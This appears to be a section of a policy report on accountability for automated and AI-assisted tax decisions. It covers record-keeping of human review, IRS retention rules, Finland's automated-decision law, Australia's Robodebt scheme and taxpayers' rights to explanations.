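An agency can often stop only part of a system. When HMRC restarted its system, it left out all travellers from Northern Ireland. In April 2026 it brought back those travelling anywhere other than Ireland, because their rate of wrong claims was similar to the rest of the country's. It still excludes Northern Ireland residents who travel to Ireland. A narrow suspension protects the people at risk and keeps most of the benefit, provided the agency knows which part is faulty. If it doesn't, it should stop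 the whole system first and restart the safe parts later.

Most returns arrive within a few months of the year, so a fault in a refund filter is likely to appear when the agency most needs the filter. Testing a replacement may take longer than the filing season. The agency has more time to replace an audit model, but the law limits how long it can wait to examine a return, and some of those deadlines can pass during a long suspension.

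An agency should therefore test the fallback before the season starts, for example by running one day's claims through it and comparing the results with the filter's. The test would show how many claims reviewers can handle and whether they still know how to judge one without a score. The agency should also decide in advance who may order the switch at short notice, including when the accountable official is on leave.

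## Records, responsibility and redress

An official's check may come into question years later, when a taxpayer appeals or the agency discovers that a model was faulty. By then the agency may have retrained the model and corrected its data, and the official may have left. Reviewers can then tell whether the check was real or a formality only if the agency saved enough evidence at the time.

### What to record about a check

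The most useful item in the record of a decision is a copy of what the official saw. If the agency stores only the score, nobody can tell later whether he overlooked a correction from the employer or never received it. An expert can run the case again if the record includes the model version and the dates of the data. The official's rank and the limits on his authority show whether he could have decided differently.

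These two sample records concern shops that a model flagged for audit:

| | Overridden flag | Accepted flag |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown | Score 0.88; card payments €31,000 above declared sales | Score 0.84; card payments €27,000 above declared sales |
| Model version | 4.2, retrained on 11 January | 4.2, retrained on 11 January |
| Data | Card payments to 31 December, loaded on 2 February | Card payments to 31 December, loaded on 2 February |
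| Documents opened | Return, card terminal contract, sister's return | Return, card terminal contract, sales ledger |
| Time spent | 34 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Decision | No audit, 6 May | Open an audit, 6 May |
| Reason | The owner's sister uses the same terminal, and her return includes the €31,000 | Only this shop uses the terminal, and the ledger leaves out nine weekends |
| Best evidence for the other choice | The contract names only one shop | The owner says he refunded customers but has sent no proof |
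| Official | M. Keller, inspector; may drop flags worth up to €10,000 in tax | J. Brandt, inspector; may drop flags worth up to €10,000 in tax |

The row on contrary evidence takes a minute to fill in and is hard to fake without reading the file. The time spent is the weakest item, because a file can stay open over lunch and an expert may need only five minutes. It is more informative across many cases. An official who accepted 300 flags in under a minute each can't have read the files. Managers should not rank staff by these times, or officials will learn to leave files open.

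### How long the records last

The IRS policy of February 2026 sets a different period for each kind of record:

| Record | How long the IRS keeps it | Problem in a long dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of an AI use | The system's life plus three years | The agency may retire the system early in the dispute |
| Prompt logs | One year | The log may disappear before the taxpayer receives a bill |
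| Test logs | Until replaced | A new test can displace the results for the version that flagged the taxpayer |
| Incident logs | The system's life | A system retired because of a fault no longer needs its log |

The IRS generally has three years from the filing of a return to assess more tax. If someone files in April 2026 and an agent uses generative AI to draft the audit report in March 2027, the prompt log can be deleted in March 2028, but the IRS may issue its notice as late as April 2029. The taxpayer then has 90 days to go to court. The Swifts, whose penalty case went as far as the Supreme Court, received the letter proposing the penalty in December 2015 and lost their last appeal in April 2026.

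Other records reduce the damage. The audit file has its own retention rules, and an agency that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence. The IRS policy requires AI systems to keep an audit trail of all access to taxpayer data. That trail can show that an agent opened a document, but not what the agent asked the AI to do with it. The duty to preserve evidence also helps little if the taxpayer first objects after the log is gone.

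A simple improvement would be to keep the prompt, the output and the reviewer's record in the taxpayer's case file until the decision can no longer be challenged. The drawback is that the agency would hold personal data for longer, so it should restrict who can open it. The agency only needs to keep prompts that contributed to a decision.

### Why the reviewer gets the blame

Suppose a model proposes adding €9,000 to a plumber's tax bill because it used an outdated report. The correction is in a system the reviewer can't open, and he has 19 minutes for the case. He approves the increase. When someone discovers the mistake, only his name is in the file, although other people chose the data, set his caseload and designed the screen he worked from.

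The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because he takes the blame for a system he had little control over. The tax policy blog Austaxpolicy describes how responsibility can spread among developers, vendors, policymakers and officials. It is fair to blame the reviewer if he ignored the correction on his screen, which is another reason to keep a copy of what the screen showed.

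Agencies make the problem worse if they record only overrides. Suppose an official overrides 100 flags and accepts 100, and makes ten mistakes in each group. The ten wrong overrides are recorded with his name and reasons, while the ten wrong acceptances look like the model's mistakes. If he starts accepting every flag, nobody will trace a mistake to him again, even though he will make more of them.

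Agencies have three main remedies. They can require officials to give reasons for following the AI as well as for overriding it, protect officials who override it in good faith, or make the accountable official share the responsibility.

Asking officials for reasons whether they accept or override a flag makes acceptances as easy to trace as overrides. If writing down why a flag was right takes two minutes, 30,000 acceptances a year would take 1,000 hours, which is time worth spending when the decisions concern audits and tax bills.

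Protection for good-faith overrides costs less and addresses officials' fear directly. It should cover honest mistakes in either direction, but not an official who never opened the file. Such protection is easy to grant on paper, but officials will believe in it only after they have seen a colleague make a reasonable mistake without losing the prospect of promotion.

Sharing responsibility with the accountable official puts pressure on the person who can change the caseload or fix the data. But if both people are responsible for everything, each may blame the other, so it is better to divide responsibility by subject. The reviewer answers for how he used the information, time and authority he had, and the accountable official answers for whether they were sufficient. Of the three remedies, reasons for both choices should come first, because without them nobody can tell whether an official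 acted in good faith or who caused the mistake.

### Finland's answer when no official decides

In Finland, the question of who is responsible for automated decisions led to a new law. Under section 118 of the constitution, officials answer for the lawfulness of their official acts, and a person harmed by an unlawful act can demand that the official be punished. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), the bill for the law, puts the Tax Administration's automated decisions at 14.5 million or more a year. No official made these decisions individually, so it was unclear who was accountable for them.

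In November 2019 parliament's deputy ombudsman, who oversees whether officials act lawfully, found the Tax Administration's automated procedure unlawful because no sufficiently precise law supported it. The agency had pointed to its "process owners", managers in charge of procedures and planning, as the people responsible, but she found their duties too general to establish who was liable for what.

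Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had already rejected a similar solution for the immigration service, which would have made its director general responsible for every automated decision. The committee called this artificial, since nobody could say which of the director general's own acts had caused a wrong decision. According to the bill, only a person can be criminally liable. Compensation is easier, because the public body must pay for harm caused by its error even if nobody can identify the employee at fault.

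Parliament passed the legislation in February 2023, and it took effect on 1 May, with 18 months for existing systems to adapt. It attaches responsibility to the work done before and after the automated decision. Vainio and Helin (2023), in *Julkisen hallinnon automaattisen päätöksenteon lainsäädäntö*, a presentation by officials of the justice and finance ministries, explain the main duties:

- An agency must write down its decision rules in ordinary language, and a named approver must check that they are lawful.
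- It must name a person responsible for quality before launch, and one responsible for monitoring and errors afterwards.
- It must publish a deployment decision that includes the name of whoever made it.
- For at least five years, it must be able to show which rules decided a case and where a person took part.

This is a better arrangement than blaming the director general, because each person answers for a task they performed. If a rule misstates the statute, the investigation starts with the person who approved it. Conviction is still far from certain, since it requires intent or negligence and a breach that is more than minor. The approver can also be a committee, which could again make it hard to establish who is responsible. Mäntylä, Karjalainen and colleagues (2022) examined officials' criminal, financial and administrative liability in *Virkavastuu julkishallinnon muuttuvassa toimintaympäristössä*,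 a study for the government, and concluded that modern administration seems to need more precisely defined duties.

The law does not solve the problem for machine learning. Software may decide a case only if the case needs no individual judgment or an official has already exercised that judgment, and people must write the rules it follows. Vainio and Helin write that this excludes AI that learns in practice. The State Treasury's deployment decision on claims for damages against the state, published in June (Valtiokonttori 2026), accordingly rules out AI and statistical models. The registry authority PRH explains that the law does not apply if software only prepares a draft and an officer checks it. A system could therefore fall outside the law even if the reviewer approves its drafts without reading them.

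Less than two years after the deputy ombudsman called its procedure unlawful, the Finnish Tax Administration described its existing practice as good for people's legal protection and asked that the law be fitted to that practice as lightly as possible, in comments on an early memorandum (Verohallinto, 2021). It still tells businesses that it may decide their tax matters partly or completely by automation, according to YTJ's *Automated decision-making*.

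The general law requires a person to handle a taxpayer's request to correct an automated decision. In a separate draft bill on taxation, the Finnish Government (2022) proposed exceptions that would let the Tax Administration automate decisions on penalties and on some of these requests. Automating the handling of requests makes sense when the software can only grant them. If it could also reject them, the same rule might give the taxpayer the same wrong answer twice. Finnish Customs does not automate sanctions, and it sends some suitable cases to officials for random and risk-based quality checks.

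The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* reports that two of the university's researchers read all the comments submitted on the legislation and got the impression that it had been drafted on the administration's terms. That is a fair concern, although the law does give citizens the names of people to hold responsible.

### Robodebt

A named official who ignores warnings is of little use. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how much harm can result. The welfare department applied a fixed rule, not machine learning, to tax office data to look for people who had been overpaid benefits.

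Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax data often showed only a total for the year, which the software spread evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, then lost his job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would calculate his income as A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year, so he would seem to have hidden A$13,000 during his 13 fortnights on benefits.

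The department had used averaging before, but its officers normally investigated a discrepancy and could ask the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they did not reply, the software could turn the average into a debt without an officer examining it. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

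Lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet still stated that no new legislation was needed. From 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals repeatedly ruled that averages could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal or change the scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm reached a similar conclusion in draft advice, but officials never had the advice finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in court.

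When a Federal Court judge approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran it, did nothing of substance when she learned of information indicating that it was illegal. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding.

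Sanctions came late and were light. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Two of the officials, Campbell and another former department head, had left the service, so the commission could not punish them. The code does not apply to ministers. The national anti-corruption body declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

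More careful officers could have saved some people from false debts, but averaging would still have been unlawful. Only senior officials and ministers could have fixed that, by stopping the scheme or changing the law. A legal warning is harder to ignore if the agency attaches it to the system's approval record and requires the accountable official to answer it in writing within, say, 30 days. If the official does not answer, the warning should go to someone outside the department.

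### What taxpayers can find out

A taxpayer who doesn't know that software decided his case may argue about the wrong thing, for example by sending more receipts when the fault is an outdated figure. In Finland, the tax decision must state that it was automated and where to find the decision to deploy the system. Many agencies give no such notice when AI only selects a return for review, since they don't regard selection as a decision.

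The taxpayer then has to reach someone who can change the result, not a call centre employee who can only read out what is on the screen. Robodebt's first letters did not include the telephone number of the team that handled these cases. A better letter would give a number for officials who can open the file, pause collection and correct the figure within a set limit.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what explanation a person can demand of an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the person has a right to know which personal data the system used and how it used them to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a formula alone is not enough. Explaining how different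 data would have changed the outcome may be sufficient.

A suitable explanation for a shopkeeper might be: "We added €27,000 to your sales because your card payments exceeded the sales you declared. If the two had matched, we would not have made this change." He can check the card payments against his bank statements.

Like Article 22 of the GDPR, the judgment does not help companies, or people whose scores an official treated only as advice. The AI Act leaves most tax systems outside its high-risk class. Owens, Stern and colleagues therefore suggest in *AI Governance and Taxpayers’ Rights in a Digital Age* that tax agencies adopt checklists for trustworthy AI now, with a new legal framework to follow. Checklists are quick to introduce, but a taxpayer can't use one in court unless the law gives it force.

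### When the agency can only point to its software

The Dutch Supreme Court held in 2018 that an authority using automated property valuations for tax must let taxpayers check the choices, data and assumptions behind them, so that they can contest the valuations on equal terms.

The comparison by Zußner and Wang covers a harder case, in which a tax authority has no explanation at all for a bill and penalty. The contributors mostly expect the taxpayer to win, but the remedy varies by country. In Britain, the court would probably cancel the decision, and the authority would have to decide again with proper reasons. In the Netherlands, the court might let the authority supply the missing reasons while the appeal is pending. In Austria, the Federal Finance Court would establish the facts and settle the tax itself, rather than accept the algorithm's result unexamined. But it could not order the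 authority to explain the algorithm, so the taxpayer might get the right bill without learning what had gone wrong.

These are experts' predictions about an invented case, and real authorities will usually find some reason to offer. The American contributors think it unlikely that a court would examine the matter afresh. That seems too pessimistic for an ordinary tax bill, because the US Tax Court decides for itself how much a taxpayer owes. But since a 1974 decision it has generally refused to examine how the IRS arrived at its notice, so taxpayers can defeat a wrong bill without ever finding out why a model selected them.

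When a court cancels or corrects such a bill, the agency should tell the accountable official, who can look for the same error in other taxpayers' bills.

### Whether disclosure helps evaders

Tax agencies object that explanations teach people how to cheat, for instance by staying just below a threshold. According to Finland's bill, documents containing audit thresholds may have to remain secret, even from the person concerned. In Zußner and Wang's example, French secrecy rules for the investigation of offences would prevent the taxpayer from seeing the source code.

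The objection is a strong reason not to publish thresholds and weights, but a weak one for refusing to tell someone which facts the agency is using against him. The shopkeeper already knows what his customers paid by card, and learning that the tax office knows too may even persuade him to declare everything next year.

In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court of Justice suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. Taxpayers can understand this kind of explanation most easily, but it can also reveal the model's threshold for selection. An adviser with 500 clients could estimate the threshold by comparing their letters. Agencies can limit this risk by explaining the final tax bill instead of the selection, changing thresholds from time to time and auditing some returns at random.

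Where the agency still needs secrecy, a judge can examine the details without showing them to the taxpayer. The Court of Justice chose this approach for trade secrets. A company that claims them must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs secrecy against disclosure in each case. The taxpayer has to trust a judge who may not understand the model, so the court may need its own expert.

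The French contributor expects the taxpayer to win even though the code stays secret, because the authority must justify its correction with evidence. An agency can therefore keep much of its selection method confidential, as long as it can prove the tax is owed without relying on that method.
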